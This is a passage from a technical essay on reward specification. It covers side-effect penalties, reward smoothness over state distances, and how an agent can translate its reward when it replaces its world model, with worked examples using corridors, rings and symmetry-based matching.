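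| Train needs a battery, designers reward keeping it running | Succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, designers don't mention it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery tests illustrate Shah and colleagues' main objection, which they also make to attainable utility preservation. Using up a battery is irreversible, so the penalty discourages it even though Alice wants the train to run. One reply is that designers can reward the effects they want and keep the penalty small. This works when the designers remember to reward keeping the train running. But designers add such penalties because they expect to forget things, and if they forget the train, the robot lets it stop.

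The apple test is a less fair criticism, because a penalty for side effects isn't meant to discover new tasks. Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should perform tasks it has inferred rather than those Alice sets. They also designed the environments to show the properties of their own algorithm, and gave it hand-chosen features that relative reachability doesn't need. The table is therefore better evidence of how each method can fail than of how often it would.

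Relative reachability would barely penalize the patient's pain during surgery, because nearly the same states remain reachable afterwards, so it accounts for that pain no better than smoothness does.

### Which distance should the assumption use?

Which states are close depends on which distance from the earlier sections we use. The table compares three pairs at γ = 0.9. For the successor distance, the agent follows a policy that leaves the vase alone. The last pair comes from the earlier example of a being that the agent can observe but not affect.

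| Pair | Successor distance | Temporal distance | Action-based distance | Equally good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact or broken | 20 | 1 step, with no way back | Positive | No |
| Two identical empty rooms, neither with an exit | 20 | Infinite | 0 | Yes |
| Being well or ill | 7.14 | 10 steps on average | 0 | No |

Reward would be smooth over the action-based distance only if the being's health had no effect on it. Reward would be smooth over temporal distance, measured from intact to broken, only if breaking the vase changed it little. The successor distance avoids both problems here, but it puts the identical rooms as far apart as possible, so an agent that knows the reward in one room learns nothing about the reward in the other. It also puts the two patients close together.

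The best distance may depend on the reward. Garvert and colleagues' participants shifted towards whichever map predicted their points, and Yang and colleagues' agent did much better once comparisons had adjusted its features. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies an alternative to the successor representation that accounts for reward as well as transitions, and reports better performance in several settings. But an agent that chooses its distance this way cannot have the guarantee until it knows the reward.

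### How few labels could refute it?

Designers have to fix both the distance and L_r before they look at any labels. Otherwise no labels could count against smoothness, because every reward function is smooth over the distance |r(s) − r(s′)|.

Once they have done so, two labels are enough if they differ by more than the distance between their states allows, as we saw in the previous section. A single comparison is less decisive because it shows only which state is better. If people prefer the intact vase in 98 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of about 3.9, but the agent also needs comparisons of other pairs to learn whether 3.9 is large.

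The right pair is hard to find because random checks often miss rare exceptions. The agent can search more efficiently by asking first about steps that are easy to take and hard to undo, which it can identify without any reward. It would then ask about both the vase and the scratch, and a person could say which one matters. This search would miss the patient who is awake and the sick being that the agent's actions can't affect, so someone who already knows that these states matter would have to label them.

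## Matching states between two models by their transitions

An agent that replaces its model of the world has to translate its reward to the new model's states. In an example from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but if the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms. The agent still knows the transition probabilities of both models, so it can look for old and new states that behave alike.

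### Two maps between the models

In his paper, Peter de Blanc proposes a procedure for matching states between two finite models with hidden states. At each step, the agent chooses an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A model with n states consists of an n × n matrix Tᵃ of transition probabilities for each action a, and a matrix A of the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. Each column corresponds to one current state.

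The procedure looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The reward of a new state is then the average reward of the old states it maps to. De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states.
- If the models are identical except for the names of their states, φ should be the relabelling that turns one into the other.
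- If the models are nearly identical, φ should be nearly such a relabelling.

He argues for the third requirement by saying that both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. This is less convincing when the old model was badly wrong, as in the atoms example.

Since a relabelling can be undone, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse of φ. With both maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, it translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. The matrix for these three steps, φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ, should be close to T₁ᵃ, where T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are the old and new models' transition matrices for action a. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

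De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses the two maps that minimise

Σ [ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over all actions. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies the sensor matrices by both maps, which their dimensions don't allow, but the paper's text describes the version above.)

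### A corridor with one more cell than expected

In de Blanc's test, the agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. Its sensors tell it whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that improved the objective, a method known as hill-climbing. It got stuck at several different local optima, and the best of 10 runs gave this φ:

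| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 3 | 4 |

Only cell 5 of the new, longer corridor maps to the old corridor's right end. It is therefore the only cell with a reward, and the agent goes to the new corridor's right end.

The simulation is only approximate in the middle cells. Suppose the agent goes right from new cell 3. In the old model, this move leads to old cell 3 or 4 with equal probability. The second map takes old cell 3 to new cell 4 about 72% of the time and to new cell 3 otherwise, and it takes old cell 4 to new cell 5. The prediction is therefore 36% for new cell 4, 50% for new cell 5 and 14% for new cell 3. The agent actually lands in new cell 4, so this step adds −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02 to the objective.

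Mapping cell 3 entirely to old cell 2 would cause a different problem. Going left would then lead to the old left end, but the agent actually arrives in new cell 2. To avoid an infinite penalty, φ⁻¹ would have to map the old left end partly to new cell 2, where the sensors give a different reading.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the old cells, since the middle two return to themselves about 85% of the time. But new cell 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time, less often than it becomes cell 2 or cell 4 (about 36% each).

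The agent should translate rewards and then recompute values, because values depend on the length of the corridor. At γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 per step at the right end, the left end of the old corridor has an optimal value of 7.29. The left end of the new corridor is one step further from the reward, so its optimal value is 6.561, and copying the old value would overestimate it.

The method assumes that actions and sensor readings have the same names in both models. De Blanc treats both as fixed properties of the agent's body. In the corridor, either the actions or the sensor readings are enough to identify the ends. The sensors identify them directly, and the left end is the only cell where going left leaves the agent in place. The rest of the structure matters only for matching the cells in between, which all have zero reward, so the test doesn't show whether the uncertain part of the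 map translates rewards well.

If the reward were in old cell 3 instead, the new rewards would be 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. An agent moving back and forth between new cells 3 and 4 would collect 0.75 per step on average. In the old corridor no policy could average more than 0.5, because the agent can't stay in a middle cell, so the higher average comes entirely from the translation.

The translation also cannot supply values for distinctions the old model lacked. If the new model includes a vase that has no effect on the agent's movements or sensors, the objective gives no reason to map "vase intact" and "vase broken" to different old states. Both would then have the same reward, even if the designers care whether the vase is broken.

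De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, or when the two models use time steps of different lengths.

### Comparing distances instead of labels

A robot that gets a new body may have different sensors and motors, so its old and new states may not be directly comparable. In that case the ordinary Wasserstein distance can't match them, because it requires a distance between each old state and each new one. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance requires only distances within each set of states. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) recommends it when those distances are meaningful but direct comparisons between the two sets are not.

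Let X and Y be the two sets, with distances d_X and d_Y, and give each state a weight so that the weights in each set add up to 1. A coupling u is a table that divides the weight of each x among the states of Y, so that each y receives exactly its own weight. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the square root of

min over u of Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where the sum runs over all x and x′ in X and all y and y′ in Y. If x is matched to y and x′ to y′, the distance between x and x′ should equal the distance between y and y′. The total is zero exactly when some one-to-one matching preserves all distances and weights. Such a matching is called an isometry.

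For example, suppose X is a corridor of three states and Y is a triangle in which every state is one step from the other two. All states have weight 1/3. However we match them, the two ends of the corridor are 2 apart but their partners are 1 apart, while the other distances agree. This pair counts once in each order, with weight 1/9 each time, so the minimum is 2/9 and the distance is about 0.47. (Splitting a state's weight between several partners doesn't reduce it here.)

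### Imitating an expert with a different body

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, use this distance to let one robot learn from another with a different body. They describe each robot's behaviour by its discounted visits to state-action pairs, and they train the imitator to minimise the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between its visits and the expert's. In practice, their method finds the best coupling between an episode from the imitator and a single expert demonstration. It then gives a higher reward to state-action pairs whose distances to the rest of the episode better match the corresponding distances in the demonstration. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises this substitute reward.

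Their main theorem supposes that isometries link the two robots' states and actions, and that these isometries preserve rewards, transition probabilities and the probabilities of starting in each state. Any policy that minimises the distance to an optimal expert policy is then isometric to an optimal policy for the imitator. The isometries turn the expert's policy into a copy that the imitator can carry out, because transitions and starting states correspond, and that is optimal, because rewards correspond. This copy is at distance zero from the expert's policy, so any minimising policy must also be at distance zero, which makes it isometric to the copy.

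The condition on rewards requires the new model's rewards to correspond to the old ones, which an agent can't check if it doesn't know the new rewards. Even when the conditions hold, a policy that is isometric to an optimal policy is not necessarily optimal.

Fickinger and colleagues tested the method with three pairs of simulated environments. In the first, the imitator's maze was a mirror image of the expert's, and it learned an optimal route. In the second, the expert swung up a pendulum, with three numbers describing each state and action, and the imitator learned to do the same with a pole on a cart, which takes five. In the third, a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah robot. It learned to move forwards in some training runs and backwards in others, because both fit the cheetah's distances. (The next section examines such ambiguities.)

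The method also helped when real rewards were rare. In one task, the agent received a reward only after balancing the pole for 10 steps in a row, and a standard algorithm learned nothing useful from this reward alone. With the substitute reward added, the agent did about as well as one that had a demonstration from its own environment.

These experiments are weak evidence for matching by dynamics, because Fickinger and colleagues use straight-line distances between the numbers that describe states and actions. Suppose a door in the middle of the corridor only opens one way. The door doesn't change the straight-line distances between cells, so a corridor with the door matches one without it perfectly, even though an agent that goes through the door can never return. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that transitions correspond, but the distance doesn't detect it. Fickinger and colleagues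 also acknowledge that their comparison ignores the order of events. Shuffling the steps of a demonstration doesn't change its distance from any other trajectory.

### Putting the dynamics into the distance

In *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein*, Chen, Lim and colleagues (2022) define a version of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance for Markov chains that accounts for transition probabilities. Computing Gromov–Wasserstein distances is NP-hard in general, so they propose a lower bound, the Weisfeiler–Lehman distance, which can be computed in polynomial time.

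The faster distance also needs an anchor. In *Distances for Markov Chains, and Their Differentiation* (2023), this is either labels from a common space or a cost for matching each state of one chain to each state of the other. If every state has the same label, the distance is zero for any two chains, just as the bisimulation metric collapses without reward. Labelling each state with its number of neighbours is not always enough either. Every state has two neighbours in both a ring of six states and two separate triangles, so these labels can't distinguish them, although an agent in one triangle can never reach the other.

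*TERRA* (2026) uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to bound how well any map between two MDPs can work. Within each MDP, the distance between two state-action pairs is their difference in reward plus the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. The paper proves that if a map preserves distances between states, its largest error in rewards and transitions is at least half the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the MDPs, so a large distance rules out a good map of this kind.

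A small distance does not guarantee that matched states have similar values, even though this version includes reward. Suppose the two MDPs have the same transitions and the same weights, but every reward has the opposite sign. The difference in reward between any two states has the same size in both MDPs, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero. The matching that achieves this distance pairs the highest-reward state in one MDP with the lowest-reward state in the other.

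### What the bounds say if both rewards are known

The generalised bisimulation metric of Tao and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares the rewards of the two MDPs directly. The formula for d(s, s′) is the same as within one MDP, except that s belongs to the first MDP and s′ to the second, and the distance again bounds the difference in optimal value. The metric also satisfies a triangle inequality across three MDPs. If an agent replaces its model twice, the distance between a state of the first model and a state of the third is at most the sum of their distances to any state of the second.

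Their transfer theorem bounds the loss from acting on a match. Suppose the agent uses a map f to find an old state for each new state s′, and then does what its old policy would do there. Its greatest loss of value compared with the best policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest d(f(s′), s′)) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (greatest loss of the policy in the old MDP).

The second term is zero if the old policy was optimal. The theorem accounts for the long-run effects of following the policy. Tao and colleagues note that an earlier bound accounted for only one step. They tested the new bound on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. The bound held in every trial, while an earlier measure of distance between MDPs failed to bound the loss.

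The bound is useless for the four- and five-cell corridors. With a reward of 1 per step at the right end and γ = 0.9, the best choice of f maps new cells 1 to 5 to old cells 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The largest distance between matched cells is then 3.84, between the two left ends. The theorem limits the loss to 76.7, although no value exceeds 10. The actual loss is zero, because going right is optimal everywhere in both corridors.

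The bound is more informative when the agent keeps its states and only corrects its transition probabilities, so no matching is necessary. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and do not change, and each next-state distribution changes by at most 0.001 in total variation. A corollary then limits the loss of the old optimal policy to 1.8 at γ = 0.9.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the metric to MDPs with different actions. They match each action in one MDP with the most similar action in the other, and define the distance between two states as the largest distance between matched actions. The transfer bound then requires a map between actions as well as one between states.

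An agent that lacks the new rewards could fill them in with a translation such as de Blanc's and then compute the metric. The metric would bound how badly the old policy could do under the translated reward. If the translation gives a broken vase the same reward as an intact one, the bound also treats the two as equally rewarding.

### Starting from a few known pairs

The problem is easier if a few pairs of corresponding states are already known. Zhu and colleagues suggest keypoint-guided optimal transport for this case. *Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport* (2023) forces each known pair to match by setting all other entries in the pair's row and column of the coupling to zero. It then matches the remaining points by their relation to the known ones.

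In the corridor, de Blanc's sensor readings provide two such pairs, one at each end. The known pairs affect how the agent fits the old model to the new one. If the agent knew only that the right ends correspond and counted steps from there, it would match new cell 3 to old cell 2, since both are two steps from the right end, and new cell 1 would have no counterpart. Knowing that the left ends also correspond makes it more reasonable to split the middle cell evenly.

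*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) learns a map between the states of two MDPs using tasks known to correspond, rather than states known to correspond. When the correct map was known, the learned map's average error was 17.3 times lower than that of the best alternative. Fickinger and colleagues explain that such methods require expert demonstrations of the same tasks in both MDPs. These demonstrations contain information about reward, because someone has to decide that a task in one MDP is the same as a task in the other.

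PEARL, a 2024 method described by Zhu and colleagues, transfers people's preferences from an old task to a new one. It matches the trajectories of the two tasks using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. To predict which of two new trajectories people would prefer, it averages their preferences between pairs of old trajectories, giving more weight to pairs that match the new pair closely.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrefO2O* that distances between raw states and actions become unreliable when tasks differ in their dynamics or goals. They first train an encoder on preferences from the old tasks, then match pairs of trajectories by their encodings. The method works across robots with different bodies, and on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks it did at least as well as methods trained on human feedback for the new task. This is evidence that people's preferences can carry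 over between related tasks. However, the distances depend partly on those preferences, so the method does not match trajectories by transitions alone.

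## When symmetry leaves the match undecided

The matching methods of the previous section look for the match that best preserves the structure of the two models. If a model is symmetric, several matches preserve its structure equally well and may carry the reward to different states. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the Gromov–Wasserstein distance with two agents that each have three states in a line. The distance shows that the two lines have the same shape, but if the states are evenly spaced, it doesn't show which ends correspond.

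### Why each symmetry gives another match

Suppose the agent doesn't know which new actions correspond to which old ones. An exact match then consists of a one-to-one map f from new states to old states and a one-to-one map g from new actions to old actions, such that

P_new(s′ | s, a) = P_old(f(s′) | f(s), g(a))

for all s, a and s′. An automorphism of the old model is a relabelling σ of its states and α of its actions that leaves all transition probabilities unchanged:

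P_old(σ(x′) | σ(x), α(b)) = P_old(x′ | x, b).

If we apply f and g first and then σ and α, we get

P_old(σ(f(s′)) | σ(f(s)), α(g(a))) = P_old(f(s′) | f(s), g(a)) = P_new(s′ | s, a),

so the combined map is also an exact match. The original match gives the new state s a reward of r(f(s)), while the combined one gives it r(σ(f(s))), which may be different.

More transition data can't help the agent choose between the two matches. Both imply the same transition probabilities for the new model, so any sequence of observed transitions is equally likely under both.

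Conversely, any two exact matches differ by an automorphism. If f and f′ are both exact, mapping each old state to the new model with f and back with the inverse of f′ relabels the old states without changing their transitions. So if an exact match exists, there are as many exact matches as automorphisms. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves both directions for CycleGAN, a method that translates one kind of image into another without paired examples. Like de Blanc's procedure, CycleGAN learns two maps that should undo each other.

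The tie holds even without an exact match, because applying an automorphism to de Blanc's two maps only reorders the transition terms in his objective and their sum stays the same.

### The mirrored corridor

In the five-state corridor, state 5 gives a reward of 1 per step. If the new model is an identical corridor and the agent has no action names or sensor readings, it can match the states in order, or it can match them in reverse (1 to 5, 2 to 4 and 3 to itself) with left and right swapped. The reversed match places the reward in state 1, so an agent that starts in the middle walks to the left end and stays there, earning 0 instead of 8.1.

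In de Blanc's example, the sensor readings and the action names each distinguish the ends, so either kind of label rules out the mirrored match. The sensor readings alone make that match's penalty infinite.

Without these labels, two requirements in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* conflict. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the models, and to be a relabelling when the models are identical apart from names. But a rule that uses only structure can't distinguish between the two relabellings of the corridor, so it would have to average them, mapping new state 1 to old states 1 and 5 with equal probability. Both ends then have a reward of 0.5, and an agent that starts in the middle is indifferent between them. If it picks an end at random, it earns 4.05 on average.

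A program like de Blanc's, which starts from random maps, would instead settle on one of the two matches by chance.

### Counting the matches

The number of matches depends on the kind of symmetry. In a ring of n states where the agent can move either way, it can match the first state to any of the n old states and then match the rest in either direction around the ring, which gives 2n matches. If the agent knows which action is clockwise, only n matches remain.

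Interchangeable objects produce many more matches. Suppose a room contains k identical boxes, and the agent moves a box by walking into it. Any reordering of the boxes leaves the transitions unchanged, so there are at least k! matches, or 3,628,800 for ten boxes. Action names don't rule out any of these matches, because the agent uses the same actions for every box.

| Model | Matches without labels | Matches with action names | Known pairs that settle the match |
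|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of five states | 2 | 1 | One state other than the middle |
| Ring of n states | 2n | n | Two states that are not opposite each other |
| k identical boxes | k! | k! | k − 1 boxes |

(For the boxes, the table assumes that the agent has already matched everything else in the room.)

Even when there are many exact matches, the chance of guessing an individual state correctly can be reasonable. In *SNAC*, Li and Chen (2021) study network alignment, the task of matching the nodes of two similar networks. They group nodes into classes that automorphisms can exchange, so the chance of picking the right node within a class is 1 divided by the class size. If only one of the ten boxes matters, the agent picks it with probability 1/10. On average, the share of states that a random exact match gets right is the number of classes divided by the number of states. The corridor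 has three classes (1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 alone), so this share is 60%. However, if an agent's only reward is at one end, the match is either correct or, if it swaps the ends, useless to the agent.

### The same ambiguity in Laplacian features

An agent can also match states by comparing their Laplacian features. The corridor's slowest non-constant eigenfunction falls from 0.95 in state 1 to −0.95 in state 5. Multiplying it by −1 gives another eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. If the agent computes this feature separately in each model and the signs happen to differ, matching equal values pairs state 1 with state 5, which is the mirrored match again.

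As Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022) note in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, k eigenfunctions allow 2ᵏ choices of sign. The corridor's five eigenfunctions allow 32, but only two of these choices correspond to matches between states. One leaves every sign alone, and the other flips the two eigenfunctions that have opposite values at the two ends. Flipping only the slower of these two gives every state except the middle one a list of values that no state in the original corridor has. Comparing all five features therefore rules out 30 of the choices, but not the one that mirrors the corridor.

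When several eigenfunctions share an eigenvalue, any rotation of them is equally valid. Lim and colleagues found shared eigenvalues in 64% of the molecules in ZINC, a standard dataset. In a ring, the cosine and sine of the agent's angle also share an eigenvalue. With six states, rotating this pair by 60 degrees moves each state's code onto its neighbour's, which is one of the ring's symmetries, but rotating it by 30 degrees puts the codes halfway between states, so it doesn't correspond to any match.

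Training can add further ambiguity. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, explain that a common objective for learning these features is minimized equally well by every rotation of the whole set, even when all the eigenvalues differ. Their objective holds the earlier features fixed while training each later one, which leaves only the signs undecided. *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021), which proposed an earlier fix, also treats the sign as arbitrary. Rotations and sign flips preserve distances between codes in a single model, but the ambiguity matters when an agent compares codes that it learned separately.

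One remedy is to make the output independent of the arbitrary choice. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) warns that a network can otherwise give different outputs for the same graph. Lim and colleagues feed each eigenfunction and its negative through the same network and add the results, and *A Graph Laplacian Eigenvector-based Pre-training Method for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a training loss that is the same for every choice of sign or rotation. But in the corridor, flipping the signs has the same effect as swapping the ends, so a network that ignores signs and processes every state the same way gives states 1 and 5 the same code. An agent that has to stand at the right end can't use this code to tell it from the left end.

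### What settles the match

Extra information that a match must preserve can only reduce the number of matches. *How Symmetric Are Real-World Graphs?* (Ball and Geyer-Schulz, 2018) gives the example of a ring of four nodes, which has 8 automorphisms. Giving the links alternating weights leaves 4, and then adding a loop at one node leaves only the trivial one. In a Markov decision process, transition probabilities correspond to the weights, and actions that leave the agent in place correspond to the loops.

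Labels don't help decide the match if they have the same symmetry as the dynamics. If a sensor reads "wall" at both ends of the corridor and "no wall" elsewhere, its readings fit the mirrored match perfectly.

A few reward labels can also settle the match, but only in states where the candidate matches predict different rewards. In the corridor, one label at either end is enough. Labels in states 2, 3 and 4 don't help because both matches predict a reward of 0 there, though knowing which old state corresponds to new state 2 would settle the match. In a ring of n states where only one has a reward, the agent may need up to n − 1 labels to find it. The agent still won't know in which direction to match the ring, but the direction doesn't matter for this reward.

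The agent can work out where to ask because it knows the old reward and can compute the old model's automorphisms. No known method is fast in all cases, but the computation is often feasible. Ball and Geyer-Schulz used existing software to find the automorphisms of graphs with up to 12 million nodes.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the old reward is the same for any two states (or state-action pairs) that an automorphism exchanges, each new state gets the same reward under every exact match. A corridor with equal rewards at both ends has this property. So does a room of identical vases if the reward is the number of intact ones. But if one vase is an heirloom that matters more than the others, the agent has to know which one it is.

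Fickinger and colleagues tested imitation in a mirrored maze, where every policy that preserves the expert's distances is optimal, so the ambiguity does no harm. They also trained a two-legged walker to imitate the cheetah robot. Only moving forwards was optimal in that task, so the runs in which the walker learned to move backwards were failures. They suggest training with several random seeds to obtain an optimal policy, but someone then has to provide a reward label by choosing between the results.

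How we should score a match also depends on whether reward shares the symmetry. Li and Chen propose counting a node as correctly matched if its partner belongs to the right class. This fairly tests whether an algorithm recognises structure, but it would give the mirrored corridor a perfect score even if reward doesn't share the symmetry.

### Are large models ever symmetric?

Corridors and rings are toy examples, and a detailed model of the world may be too irregular to have symmetries. *Asymmetric Graphs* (Erdős and Rényi, 1963) proves that almost all finite graphs have none. If we link each pair of n vertices with probability one half, the chance that the graph has an automorphism other than the identity shrinks to zero as n grows. Making most such graphs symmetric requires adding or deleting nearly n/2 links.

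However, the models that agents use are not random graphs. Ball and Geyer-Schulz analysed 902 graphs from an online repository and found symmetries in about 70% of them. More than half of the graphs were of chemical origin, and these were mostly small. The symmetries were usually minor, with a median of 4 automorphisms per graph. In *The Impact of Graph Symmetry on Clustering*, Ball and Geyer-Schulz also cite a larger study of theirs, which found symmetries in over 70% of 1,699 graphs, including the original 902. They add that many of the asymmetric graphs in the first study were artificially generated benchmarks.

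Models can also be more symmetric than the world they describe. Ten real boxes differ in their scratches and dents, but a model that applies the same rule to every box makes them exactly interchangeable.

Erdös and Rényi also proved that nearly n/2 changes are always enough to make two vertices interchangeable. They pick the two vertices whose links differ least and delete the links that only one of them has. A graph with 1,000 vertices needs at most 499 changes. A random graph of that size has about 250,000 links, so errors in 0.2% of them could make two vertices interchangeable. Random errors are very unlikely to fall in exactly those places, so this matters little for random graphs, but a model with repeated parts may need far fewer changes.

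### Models that are almost symmetric

A slight asymmetry makes one match fit best, but the agent may need a lot of data to find it. Suppose every move in the corridor fails 10% of the time, except that the move from state 4 to state 5 fails 11% of the time. The agent knows these probabilities in the old model and estimates them in the new one, again without action names or sensors. To choose between the two matches, it can only compare how often it fails to reach each end from the neighbouring state. After 100 attempts at each end, it picks the mirrored match about 41% of the time. It needs about 5,000 attempts at each end to reduce this error rate to 5%.

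Even with perfect estimates, the mirrored match raises the transition terms of de Blanc's objective by only about 0.002, while a single step in his own example added 1.02. Despite this small difference in fit, an agent that starts in the middle earns 0 instead of about 7.9 if it uses the mirrored match.

Moriakov and colleagues observed near-symmetry in experiments with images. They trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the natural solution is to leave every image unchanged. The network instead tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. The ten digits are about equally common in the data, so almost any permutation preserves the distribution of images.

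In a second experiment, they translated between two types of brain scan. Brains look roughly the same when flipped left to right, and flipping the network's output raised its loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. But the flipped images had roughly seven times the squared error in one direction of translation and eleven times in the other. When they trained the network with a penalty for changing the images, flipping the output raised the loss fivefold, from 0.46 to 2.31. The penalty works like known correspondences, because it compares the two types of scan pixel by pixel. The experiment shows that the loss is a poor guide to the right match. It doesn't show that training usually finds the wrong one, because these networks had not learned to flip the scans.

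### When the wrong match fits best

So far the correct match has always fitted at least as well as any other. This can fail if the two models differ in more than naming, and they usually do, because an agent usually replaces its model to correct errors in the old one.

Suppose the old model has a slippery patch in state 4 of the corridor, where half of all moves fail. The agent then discovers that the patch is really in state 2, but everything else in the model was right. Without action names or sensor readings, the mirrored match fits the new model exactly, while the correct match pairs slippery states with normal ones. Because the patch removes the corridor's symmetry, the mirrored match is the only exact one, and it carries the reward to the wrong end. More data would only make the agent more confident in this wrong match. Irregular details therefore help only if they are the same in both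 models.

Researchers usually test network alignment under easier conditions. The two graphs are typically identical except for noisy or missing links, according to *Refining Network Alignment to Improve Matched Neighborhood Consistency* (2021). The paper proves that if links are missing at random, an accurate match mostly pairs the neighbours of each node with the neighbours of its partner. It also notes that a match can pair all neighbours perfectly and still be wrong.

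In the corridor with the misplaced patch, knowing which action means "go left" would be enough to reject the mirrored match. Going left from state 1 always leaves the agent in place, but under the mirrored match, it would move the agent to state 2.
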